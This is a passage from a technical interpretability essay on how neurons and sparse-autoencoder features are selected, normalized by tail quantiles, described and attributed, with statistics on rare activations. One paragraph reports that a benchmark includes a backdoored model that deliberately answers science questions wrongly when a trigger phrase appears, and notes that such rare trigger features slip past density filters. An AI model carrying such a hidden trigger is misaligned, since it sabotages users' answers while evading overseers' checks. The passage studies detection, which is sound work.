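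The other open question is whether the 100,000 cases are tokens or excerpts. Choi and colleagues pick exemplars by the highest activation in each excerpt, and a quantile could use the same excerpt maxima. If a neuron exceeds some level in 1 of 100,000 excerpts, and on only one token each time, it exceeds that level on 1 token in 9.5 million. If it instead stays above the level for all 65 tokens after the chat opening, the rate is about 1 token in 146,000. Switching from tokens to excerpt maxima would therefore raise the threshold much more for neurons that respond to single words than for neurons that respond to whole passages, and the single-word neurons would drop in the ranking. Excerpt maxima would also have to leave out the 30-token chat opening, because otherwise no excerpt's maximum could be lower than the neuron's highest activation on the opening.

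### Is 9.8 bigger than 9.11?

In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt uses Monitor to study puzzling behaviors, such as language models often answering that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. When Llama made this mistake, the clusters Monitor displayed included neurons described as responding to the September 11 attacks and others described as responding to Bible verses. Both associations may explain the error, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

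The Monitor team then set the activations of the Bible-verse neurons to zero and tested the model on comparisons of this kind. Accuracy rose from 55%, barely above chance, to 76%, so the neurons evidently contribute to the error.

It is less clear that the model was treating the numbers as Bible verses. Choi and colleagues report that "bible" neurons in Monitor are also active on examples unrelated to the Bible, and suggest that such neurons may represent several concepts at once. If so, zeroing the neurons also removes the other concepts, and removing any of these could have caused the improvement. Choi and colleagues also caution that the clustering sometimes fails to produce informative groups, so a user can't conclude much from the absence of a cluster.

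The experiment does not isolate the effect of normalization, because zeroing the same neurons would give 76% no matter how the team had found them. Testing whether the quantile mattered would require ranking the neurons by raw activation or by share of the maximum instead, with the same prompt, descriptions, classifier and clustering, and checking whether the Bible cluster still appears. It might, if these neurons are active enough to rank near the top under any scheme. But their raw activations may be small, and they may have ranked high only because they were divided by the quantile.

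### Limits on activation density

Many projects select units before looking at any prompt, and the simplest rule is to exclude those that fire too often or too rarely. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) test methods for writing natural-sounding text that strongly activates a given SAE feature. They excluded features active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, because results for features that are almost always or almost never active would be hard to interpret. They then picked 205 features by hand, covering different densities, vocabularies and lengths of text, and avoided features associated with sensitive or protected attributes.

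In a sample of 3.1 million tokens, the size Neuronpedia uses for some of its feature pages, the lower limit is about 31 active tokens. A feature that is active on fewer tokens than that has a 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile of zero, so Monitor's formula would give it no score either.

The same exclusion limits affect different SAEs differently. Graham and colleagues used two SAEs, with about 16,000 and 131,000 features. Features in the larger one tend to be more specific and fire less often, so they divided its cutoffs for "low" and "high" density by about eight. A low-density feature is active on less than 0.1% of tokens in the smaller SAE and less than 0.012% in the larger. But they give only one pair of exclusion limits for both SAEs. If densities shrink in proportion to the number of features, the lower limit removes more of the larger SAE's features, and the upper limit removes fewer.

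Excluding the densest features could also remove meaningful ones, including some whose subject depends on the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes examples in Gemma-2-2B. One fires on passages about children's mental health in one document and about promotions at the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's in another. A second feature, paired with the first, fires on mentions of a podcast in the first document and on financial measures in the second. Each seems to follow one of the main themes of a document, whatever that theme is. Keeping such features would not guarantee a useful description, since their top excerpts from different documents have no subject in common.

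A feature may fall below the lower limit on firing frequency only because the reference corpus lacks its subject. Graham and colleagues also include models with a hidden trigger, such as one that deliberately answers science questions wrongly when the prompt contains "lovely blooming flower". A feature for such a phrase would almost never fire on ordinary text, so the lower limit would exclude it. Their trigger tests avoid this problem by targeting the model's output instead of a feature.

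Text from outside the corpus can also activate a feature much more strongly than its exemplars do. In *ContextBench*, prompts from the best method reached an average normalized activation of 3.79, compared with 0.85 for the features' known top examples.

### Keeping the top 200

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use a different rule for SAEs trained on image models. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches, which take the place of tokens. Each SAE has 12,288 features, too many to describe with a language model in every experiment, so they drop any feature active on 320 patches or fewer, rank the rest by average activation over all images, and describe the top 200, or 1.6% of the dictionary.

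A feature must be active on a fixed minimum number of patches, so the density required depends on the size of the dataset. The minimum is 0.35% of patches for the set of 5,794 bird photographs, and it would be 0.035% with ten times as many photographs.

The ranking uses raw activations, so features that fire often or have a large scale come first. One selected feature responds to patches of grass, leaves, sky and feathers, but its description mentions only green vegetation. Its activation is higher on a patch of sky (6) than on a patch of grass (5).

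The selection also affects how to interpret the study's scores. Chiaburu and colleagues compute the same kind of correlation score as Choi and colleagues and average it over the selected features. One type of SAE averaged between 0.02 and 0.16, depending on the images and the image model, while another averaged between 0.28 and 0.43. In the first type, 20% of the features are active on each patch, so the average density is ten times the level at which Graham and colleagues exclude a feature. In the second, the average density is below 1%. The first type's low scores may be typical of its whole dictionary, or the ranking may have picked the dictionary's most general features. An average over the top 200 features can't distinguish between these explanations.

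The table below applies the rules to four invented SAE features on a corpus of 10 million tokens. The ranking rule still requires more than 320 activations, but here it keeps two features instead of 200.

| Feature | Active tokens | Average over all tokens | Within density limits | Top two by average | Tail quantile above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 1,500,000 | 0.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
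| Legal text | 50,000 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rare disease | 500 | 0.0005 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A secret password | 5 | 0.000006 | No | No | No |

Only the legal text feature passes every test. The password feature fails all of them, even though it is the one a safety researcher would most want to find. Adding more text of the same kind would not help, because the password would remain just as rare.

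### Searching and explaining on request

Neuronpedia leaves more of the selection to its users. They can search over 50 million units by the wording of the units' explanations, which finds only units that already have one. They can also run their own text through a model to find the units that match it best, whether or not those units have explanations. The results of this second method depend on how the site ranks units, and the home page mentions "top matches" without specifying whether the ranking uses raw or normalized activations.

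Many units have no explanation to search. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million new neurons and 1.3 million explanations from the community in the same post. Even if each explanation were for a different new neuron, only 15% of those neurons would have one. Visitors can request an explanation on a unit's page, so which units get one depends partly on which units users look at. On one feature page, an automated account requested the explanation, GPT-4o-mini wrote it, and nobody has scored it. That explanation, "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", could apply to a large share of prose.

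The explanation also depends on how much of the unit's activity the language model is shown. One of Neuronpedia's methods provides 24 tokens around the unit's highest activation in an excerpt, along with the ten output tokens that the unit promotes most. This works well if the unit has a single meaning. For neurons with several meanings, *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks down the high-activation texts into simple components, groups them by meaning, and writes a separate explanation for each group, which it then revises using the neuron's actual activations. A single explanation would leave out the neuron's less prominent meanings.

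### Newer tools from Transluce

Transluce's more recent work selects neurons by attribution, so it does not need a tail quantile. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) multiply each neuron's activation by an estimate of how much the output changes per unit of activation. The neuron's arbitrary scale cancels out of this product.

One rule is to add up the scores the model gives its five most likely next tokens and keep every neuron that contributes at least 0.5% of the total. As written, this rule drops neurons that lower the total, however large their effect. It can also drop a neuron that raises one of the five scores and lowers another by the same amount, because the two effects cancel in the sum.

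In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The rule selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues had already excluded 12 neurons by hand from all of their examples, and they picked out 23 of the 257 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. The groups matter to the answer, but the other 234 neurons also passed the threshold, and Arora and colleagues left most of them out because of their descriptions.

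This method still depends partly on reference text, because it uses the descriptions from Choi and colleagues, which draw on a mixture of chat and web excerpts. In separate tests of whether a small set of neurons is enough for a task, Arora and colleagues set all other neurons to their average activation over a dataset, so the results depend partly on that dataset.

A newer Transluce library groups neurons before describing them. Arora and Wu, in *TransluceAI/circuits*, describe a pipeline called ADAG, which works on Llama and Qwen models. It traces the important neurons across a dataset and groups those with similar patterns of activation and effect. It then writes a description for each group, based on the inputs that activate the group and its effect on the output. Because the groups don't depend on existing descriptions, a bad description can't remove a neuron before clustering, as it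 could in Monitor. However, the user has to choose the dataset, and a neuron that has little effect on any prompt in that dataset never gets into a group.

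## How rare must an activation be to count as high?

Monitor's cutoff of 1 in 100,000 is a choice. A stricter cutoff counts fewer activations on ordinary text as high, but measuring it takes more text.

### How much text a tail quantile needs

A tail quantile from any corpus is an estimate of the value that unlimited text of the same kind would give. Let *n* be the number of reference tokens and *p* the tail share, meaning the share of tokens above the threshold. If the tokens are independent, the number of exceedances varies around *np* with a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the tail share is therefore about

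√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

For *p* = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| Reference tokens | Expected exceedances | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 3 | 56% |
| 3.1 million | 31 | 18% |
| 122 million | 1,220 | 3% |
| 3 billion | 30,000 | 0.6% |

Both middle rows are sizes that Neuronpedia uses. Some newer feature pages use the larger one, which is 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each from two chat datasets. Three billion tokens is roughly a third of the web text that Choi and colleagues collected.

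A researcher might set the threshold at the third-highest activation among 320,000 tokens. There is a 90% chance that the unit's true rate of exceeding that value is between 1 in 390,000 and 1 in 51,000. If the researcher instead uses the 31st-highest activation among 3.1 million tokens, the range narrows to between 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 77,000.

The estimated threshold often has a smaller percentage error than the estimated share of tokens above it. Suppose the share of tokens with activations above *v* is e^(−v/s), where *s* is the unit's scale. The 1-in-100,000 quantile is then 11.5*s*, and an 18% error in the tail share moves it by only about 0.18*s*, or 1.6%. A few million tokens may therefore be enough for dividing activations by the quantile, even if they are too few for stating exactly how rare an activation is.

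Small samples can also make rare events look impossible. Balcells and colleagues counted how often pairs of SAE features in neighboring layers fire on the same token, and treated 10 or fewer joint firings as "never". Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs counted as never firing together in 2 million tokens, but only 86% did in 10 million. They settled on 10 million tokens after finding that 100 million gave nearly the same similarity scores.

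For SAE features, the cutoff also has to account for how often the feature is active. Neuronpedia lists a Gemma-2-27B feature that responds to words such as "percentile" and has an activation density of 0.021%, or about 660 of 3.1 million tokens. A 1-in-100,000 threshold selects the top 5% of that feature's active tokens, but only the top 0.08% for a feature with a density of 1.277%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that feature densities are roughly log-normally distributed and that typical densities fall as dictionaries grow. In the largest SAE from Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 of 34 million features were active on an average token, so the average density was below 1 in 100,000. If densities there have the same skewed shape, most features are below that average and have a 1-in-100,000 quantile of zero.

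### Neighboring tokens and repeated documents

The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again. Church measured this effect in newswire articles in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*. The chance that an article mentioned Manuel Noriega, the deposed ruler of Panama, was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be about 0.006², or 0.000036. The actual chance was about 0.0045, more than a hundred times as high.

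Some words cluster within documents much more than others of similar frequency. When "Kennedy" appeared in the first half of an article from 1990, it appeared again in the second half 27% of the time, compared with 5% for "except". The activations above the threshold are therefore likely to be concentrated in fewer documents for a unit that responds to a name than for one that responds to an everyday word.

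In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found a similar pattern in two language models. After an SAE feature fired, the model's vectors on later tokens still pointed partly in that feature's direction. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control text assembled from unrelated sentences, and at very different rates for different features. These results suggest that the size of clusters of exceedances varies from unit to unit, but they don't measure that size, because vectors can stay partly aligned with a feature without its activation staying above an extreme threshold.

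Statisticians describe such clustering with the extremal index, θ. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) explains it as the reciprocal of the expected number of values above a high threshold in a cluster. In one example, each value is the largest of three consecutive random numbers. One very large number produces three large values in a row, so θ is 1/3.

If every cluster contains *c* exceedances, then *np* exceedances come from *np/c* independent events, and the relative error rises to √(c/(np)). With clusters of five, the 31 exceedances in 3.1 million tokens come from about six events, and the error is 40% instead of 18%. The error is even larger when clusters vary in size, because a few big clusters can make up most of the count.

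Using many short excerpts limits the error that clustering adds. Choi and colleagues used at most 65 tokens of each text after the chat opening, so no cluster within an excerpt can be larger than 65 tokens. Even if every cluster were that large, the error for 30,000 exceedances would be about 5%, provided that the excerpts are independent.

Short excerpts also leave out later positions in a text, where activations may be distributed differently. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that correlations between a model's token vectors change with position, and that the vectors become more complex as the text goes on. A threshold measured on the first 65 tokens could therefore be wrong for the thousandth, and more short excerpts wouldn't correct it. The paper studied whole vectors, though, so it doesn't establish how much the tails of individual units' distributions change.

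Repeated documents can produce much larger clusters. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) found the prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" almost 1,000 times in LMSYS-Chat-1M. When they removed prompts that scripts had probably generated, the number of English conversations fell from 777,000 to 295,000.

Choi and colleagues used the entire dataset. Identical prompts after an identical opening produce identical activations, so a neuron that peaks on "dot" would have almost 1,000 copies of the same extreme value, about 330 in each third of the corpus. If a third is half chat, it has at most 43 million tokens after the opening and about 430 activations above the threshold, and copies of this one prompt could account for three quarters of them. If chat makes up only 0.65%, the third has about 3.3 billion tokens and 33,000 activations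 above the threshold, and the copies account for 1%.

Web text has duplicates too. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing copies within each crawl of the web but not across crawls, because the broader methods tested did not produce better models. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear many times. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes selecting FineWeb documents about manufacturing and then removing about 80% of them as copies or as too similar in meaning. But FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens, so a random sample of 10 billion will rarely include two copies of the same page. Repeated chat prompts are probably a bigger problem for the corpus from Choi and colleagues.

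Researchers can check a quantile estimate by computing it separately on several parts of the corpus. They should put all copies of a document in the same part. Otherwise, every part may contain a copy of the same document, and the results will agree even though the estimate is poor.

### Why the maximum keeps rising

As the corpus grows, a tail quantile approaches a fixed value, but the maximum may keep rising because any new token can exceed it. The table shows the value that a unit exceeds on one token in *n*, which is close to the typical maximum of *n* independent tokens. Each row uses its own distribution's unit of scale.

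| Shape of the distribution | 3.1 million tokens | 122 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Exponential | 15.0 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Power law (share above v is v⁻⁴) | 42 | 105 | 234 |

For a unit with an exponential tail, dividing an activation of 10 by the maximum gives a score of 0.67 with the smallest corpus and 0.46 with the largest. For a unit with the power-law tail, the same activation scores 0.24 and 0.04. No single correction factor can make scores from the two corpora comparable, because the maxima of different units grow at different rates with corpus size.

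Using corpora of equal size removes this trend but not the randomness. The maximum of a power-law unit like the one in the table has a standard deviation of about 42% of its average, however large the corpus is. Clustering also lowers the typical maximum. Buriticá and colleagues explain that the maximum of *n* dependent values behaves like the maximum of θ*n* independent ones. With θ = 1/3, a corpus of 3 million tokens has the same typical maximum as 1 million independent tokens.

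Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate a rare quantile from more common ones. For a wide class of distributions, activations above a high threshold *u* approximately satisfy

share above v = (share above u) × (1 + ξ(v − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. Suppose a unit exceeds 2 on 1 token in 1,000, and σ is 0.5. Its 1-in-100,000 quantile is then about 4.3 if ξ is zero, but 6.3 if ξ is 0.25. The extrapolation depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate from a small sample.

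In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler extrapolation on a model's outputs. For each of many prompts, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. They converted these probabilities to scores and, using the ten highest, fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored above it. They then extended the line to predict the largest probability in a much bigger set of prompts.

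Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the maximum over 10,000 to 90,000 prompts 72% of the time. They underestimated the maximum in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The paper warns that a line through ten points is sensitive to which prompts are sampled.

*Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) also reports reliable estimates from a small test set, for how often a network's errors exceed a given size. Neither work used activations, which may be harder to extrapolate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that the distribution of an SAE feature's activations often has several peaks, especially in early layers. If a feature activates moderately on many ordinary words and much more strongly on a single rare phrase, a curve fitted to the moderate activations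 won't predict the strong ones.

With billions of tokens, counting how many activations exceed a given value is simpler and safer than fitting a curve to the tail of the distribution. A fitted tail is still useful when the corpus is small, or when a new activation is higher than every recorded one and counting can't show how rare it is.

### How many units pass by chance

Even an accurate threshold lets many units through, because a model has so many of them. If each of Llama's 458,752 neurons has its own 1-in-100,000 threshold, the expected number of positive exceedances on a random reference token is

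458,752 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 4.6.

An average of 4.6 high activations per token gives about 460 over 100 tokens. Negative activations with their own thresholds add another 460. These averages hold even if the neurons tend to fire together, although the count on any single token can then be far from 4.6. If the 100,000 cases in Monitor's rule are excerpts instead of tokens, the average is 4.6 per excerpt.

Each neuron may be responding to something real in the text, so these exceedances are not random noise. But they occur at this rate on ordinary text, so finding a few hundred in a prompt is not evidence that the prompt is unusual. Monitor ranks neurons instead of applying a threshold, so some neurons will be at the top of its list for any prompt.

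Lowering *p* reduces the count. To expect only one exceedance of either sign in a 100-token prompt, we would need

p = 1 / (2 × 458,752 × 100) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 1 token in 92 million. A corpus of 3 billion tokens would have only 33 exceedances of such a threshold, which gives a 17% error before any allowance for clustering. In 3.1 million tokens there would usually be none. So strict a threshold would also exclude many neurons that respond to the prompt's actual subject.

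A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) uses one in a search for neurons whose average activation differs between original and AI-written prose. The search tests 98,304 neurons with an overall error rate of 0.001, so the error rate allowed for each neuron is 0.001/98,304, or about 10⁻⁸.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows what can happen without a correction. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's experiment, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from movie reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, although the model had learned nothing. A standard correction should remove these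 correlations. The paper warns that other findings can survive such a correction and still be no stronger than those from a random network.

When a group of neurons shares a theme, it is useful to compare the number that pass the threshold with the number that pass it on unrelated prompts of the same length. Suppose 0.5% of neurons have descriptions that mention the Bible. On average, these neurons would then produce about 2.3 of the 460 positive exceedances in 100 reference tokens. Three would be unremarkable, and even 15 might be too if the neurons tend to fire together. Running many unrelated prompts would show how often 15 occur, which can't be determined from the average alone.

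### How the mix of text sets the threshold

Each unit's expected rate of 1 in 100,000 applies to the reference corpus as a whole, and it can be very different in the corpus's parts. If a share *w* of the tokens is chat and the rest is web text, then for any activation *v*,

S(v) = w × S_chat(v) + (1 − w) × S_web(v),

where each *S* is the share of tokens on which the unit exceeds *v*. The threshold is the value of *v* at which the whole sum equals *p*. It is not the weighted average of the thresholds for chat and web text.

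For a unit that fires only in chat, the second term is zero, so the threshold is the value *v* at which S_chat(*v*) = *p*/*w*. If *p* = 10⁻⁵ and the mixture is 1% chat, the unit exceeds its threshold on 1 in 1,000 chat tokens. If the mixture is 50% chat, it does so on 1 in 50,000, so the same unit counts as highly active in conversations fifty times less often.

The effect on the threshold depends on the shape of the tail. In the invented example below, each unit is active on 1% of tokens in the text it responds to, and those activations are exponentially distributed with mean 1.

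| Where the unit fires | Threshold with 1% chat | Threshold with 50% chat | Score for an activation of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 2.3 | 6.2 | 2.17 or 0.80 |
| Web text only | 6.9 | 6.2 | 0.72 or 0.80 |
| Both equally | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.72 in both cases |

The chat-only unit scores three times as high as the others when the mixture is 1% chat, but the same as the web-only unit when it is 50% chat. A project that stores the tail shares for chat and web text separately can calculate the threshold for any other mixture without rerunning the model.

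The mixture also limits how many exceedances to expect on chat alone. Since w × S_chat(v) can't be larger than *p*, no neuron can exceed its threshold on more than p/w of chat tokens. Across Llama's 458,752 neurons, the average number of positive exceedances per chat token is at most 459 if the reference corpus is 1% chat and at most 9.2 if it is 50% chat.

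## Do the strongest activations show what a unit does?

Descriptions of units, including those from Choi and colleagues, are usually based on the strongest activations in the reference distribution. These descriptions fit weaker activations only if the unit responds to the same thing at every strength, and research on image models suggests that many units don't.

### Labels from the top 0.5%

The practice has a well-known precedent in *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced an automatic way to label the units of image models. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe the procedure in detail. An image unit has one activation at each point of a grid over the image. The reference corpus is Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts such as colors, materials and objects, most of them marked pixel by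 pixel. For each unit, Zhou and colleagues choose a threshold T so that

P(activation > T) = 0.005

over all positions in all images. They enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the image, mark the region above T, and compare it with each concept:

IoU = (pixels in both the region and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them).

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the region has 1,000 pixels, horses cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both, the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

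Zhou and colleagues chose such a strict threshold to get specific labels. They compared thresholds from the top 0.25% to the top 4% of activations. At 0.5%, one unit was labeled paintings and another horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was the color brown. Thresholds stricter than 0.5% produced fewer object labels.

The change to "brown" might mean that weaker activations respond to color, but it could also come from the arithmetic of IoU, which can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. If a color covers 10% of all pixels, its IoU can reach at most 0.05 when the unit's region is 0.5% of the pixels, but 0.4 when the region is 4%. So a looser threshold favors concepts that cover more pixels, whatever the unit responds to. But area doesn't explain everything. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered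 Compositional Explanations* that looser thresholds make color labels more common and object labels less common, although colors and objects cover similar areas on average.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the 0.5% threshold for images but replaced single labels with logical formulas. Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.17 with a ten-concept formula that includes baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields. Over all 512 units in the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this gain is automatic, because a longer formula can fit the region more flexibly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search may also miss the best formula, because it keeps only a few candidates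 at each step.

Mu and Andreas examined 128 units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. This figure covers only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they counted every activation above zero, so their method doesn't depend on a strict threshold.

### Five ranges of activation

La Rosa and colleagues applied the same kind of search to the rest of the distribution. They used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges of similar values. They then searched for the formula of up to three concepts that best matched the regions in each range. The search would normally take over an hour per unit, but a shortcut for ruling out bad formulas reduced it to less than two minutes.

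The table shows their results for the last layer of ResNet-18, an image model trained to recognize scenes. The last column gives the share of the model's predictions that changed when they masked the activations in each range.

| Range | Average IoU | Unspecialized | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
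| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | – | 12.9% |

The lowest range has the highest IoU but the least informative labels. These are often combinations of colors, such as "black or blue or gray", and the same few recur for many units. La Rosa and colleagues got this kind of label in every range when they ran their search on untrained networks. They concluded that the search returns these default labels when activations are effectively random, and they call a range with such a label *unspecialized*. A high IoU is therefore not enough to show that a description is meaningful.

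Unspecialized activations are those near zero, which are not always the lowest. La Rosa and colleagues also tested a layer of DenseNet-161 whose activations can be negative, and found that 95% of the middle ranges were unspecialized, compared with 5% of the lowest and 5% of the highest. This is another reason to describe the two ends of a gated neuron's distribution separately.

Many units show what La Rosa and colleagues call *progressive specialization* in their activations above the unspecialized range. The weaker of these activations occur for general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and the stronger ones for more specific objects. One unit, for example, responds to streets in more specific settings as its activation increases. The weaker activations also tend to fall on the surroundings of the object that produces the strong ones. For these units, a label based only on the strongest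 activations is correct but too narrow.

For other units, the strongest activations are misleading. Another unit in the same layer responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and found that about 85% had unrelated labels across the five ranges. Mu and Andreas found unrelated labels in 31% of units, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they looked only at the strongest activations, while La Rosa and colleagues required the labels from all five ranges to be related. La Rosa and colleagues caution that judging whether labels are related is subjective.

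They take the similar figures in the last column as evidence that the model uses the full range of activations. However, masking only the top 0.5% changed as many predictions as masking the second range, which presumably contains far more activations. Each of the strongest activations therefore seems to matter more than each of the others, though the model relies on those too.

### How much of the effect comes from the top?

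Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this directly. They took ResNet-50, another image model, and set one unit at a time to zero while it classified 50,000 images. They define the unit's impact on an image x as

I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2.

ΔAcc is a score for the image divided by the total number of images the model classifies correctly. The score is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly only with the unit, −1 if only without it, and 0 otherwise. ΔL is the loss (prediction error) with the unit minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss over all images. A positive impact means the unit helps.

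They then rank the images by the unit's average activation and calculate the Top Impact of the highest share β:

TI(β) = (sum of |I(x)| over the top β of images) / (sum of |I(x)| over all images).

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table shows their averages, along with a simple model explained below.

| Most activating images | First layer | Last block of layers | All units | Simple model |
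|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33.0% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

One popular labeling method uses a unit's top 15 images, which account for about 0.26% of its impact. Another uses the top 100, which account for 1.5%. Each of the top 15 has about nine times the impact of an average image, but 15 images are too few to make up much of the total.

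The simple model assumes that activations follow an exponential distribution and that a unit's impact is proportional to its activation. Top Impact is then β × (1 + ln(1/β)), which is close to the measured averages. Even if the unit responded to the same concept at every activation strength, the top 15 images would account for only 0.27% of its impact in this model. A low Top Impact therefore shows that most of a unit's impact comes from other images, but it doesn't show that a label based on the top images would be wrong for them.

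Evidence that a label is wrong has to come from the images themselves. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit whose strongest activations are on snow and skiing, and whose weaker ones are on dogs and similar animals. Descriptions from earlier methods leave out the dogs. The connection might be sled dogs, but a reader wouldn't guess that from a description that mentions only snow.

They instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + ..., and fit the sum to activations of every strength. They used each method's descriptions to predict activations on 10,000 new images. The average correlation with the true activations was 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for the best earlier method, and 0.38 for the weighted sums.

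### Zero, mean and resampled baselines

To measure a unit's effect, we have to compare its actual activation with some alternative, called the baseline. The choice can change the answer. Top Impact uses zero, but Oikarinen and Weng use the unit's mean in another test, where they replace its true activations with predicted ones:

score = 1 − (change in loss with the predictions) / (change in loss with the mean).

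Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the mean for every image scores 0. Network Dissection's labels score 0.017, and the weighted sums score 0.073. So even descriptions that cover the whole range leave most of a unit's effect unexplained.

The zero baseline may make impact look more evenly spread across images in the Top Impact measurement. Suppose a unit's activation is always 5 plus an exponentially distributed value with mean 1, and its impact is proportional to the difference from the baseline. With zero as the baseline, every image has a large impact, and the top tenth accounts for only 14% of the total. With the mean as the baseline, the top tenth accounts for 31%. A constant component like the 5 in this example could explain the first layer's figure of 12.4%, and repeating the measurement with the mean as the baseline would show whether it does. Top Impact also adds up absolute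 values, so small random effects accumulate across images instead of canceling out.

Replacing each activation in turn is slow, so many tools use attribution instead, which in its simplest form is the activation times the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the activation rises). The formula comes from treating the output y as a straight line. For an activation *a*, a baseline *b* and a gradient *g*,

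y(a) − y(b) ≈ (a − b) × g.

Setting *b* to zero gives a × g. The usual formula therefore compares the unit with zero, although no baseline appears in it. These invented examples show how much this matters:

| Unit | Activation | Mean | Gradient | Attribution from zero | Attribution from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated neuron close to its mean | 2 | 1.9 | 3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Gated neuron at zero | 0 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
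| Sparse SAE feature | 2 | 0.0004 | 3 | 6 | 6.0 |

With a zero baseline, the first neuron looks important even though its activation is ordinary. The second looks irrelevant, although its activation is higher than usual and raises the output compared with a typical token. The choice of baseline hardly matters for the SAE feature because its mean activation is almost zero.

A zero baseline does not depend on a reference corpus, and it suits questions about a unit's total contribution. A mean baseline suits questions about what makes this prompt different from others, but it changes with the corpus and may be a value the unit never takes. A resampled baseline avoids such values by using the unit's activations on randomly chosen reference tokens and averaging the effects.

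Suppose a unit's activation a is 0 on half of the reference tokens and 4 on the other half, and the output is y = max(0, a − 3). If the activation is now 4, the output and the gradient are both 1.

| Baseline | Estimate from the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 1 |
| Mean (2) | 2 | 1 |
| Resampled (0 or 4) | 2 on average | 0.5 on average |

All three estimates are too high because the output stops falling once the activation drops below 3. The resampled baseline gives the smallest actual change because half of the replacements are the same as the current activation. If the output were linear in the activation, the mean and resampled baselines would give the same change on average.

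A neuron can have a high attribution without a high activation, since a large gradient is enough. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions, which cover only the strongest activations, might not fit such neurons. When Monitor ranks neurons by attribution, it may therefore show a description of an important neuron that has little to do with that neuron's role in the prompt. Ranking by activation divided by the tail quantile reduces this problem because it favors neurons whose activations are close to those in the exemplars.

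### Exemplars from the whole range

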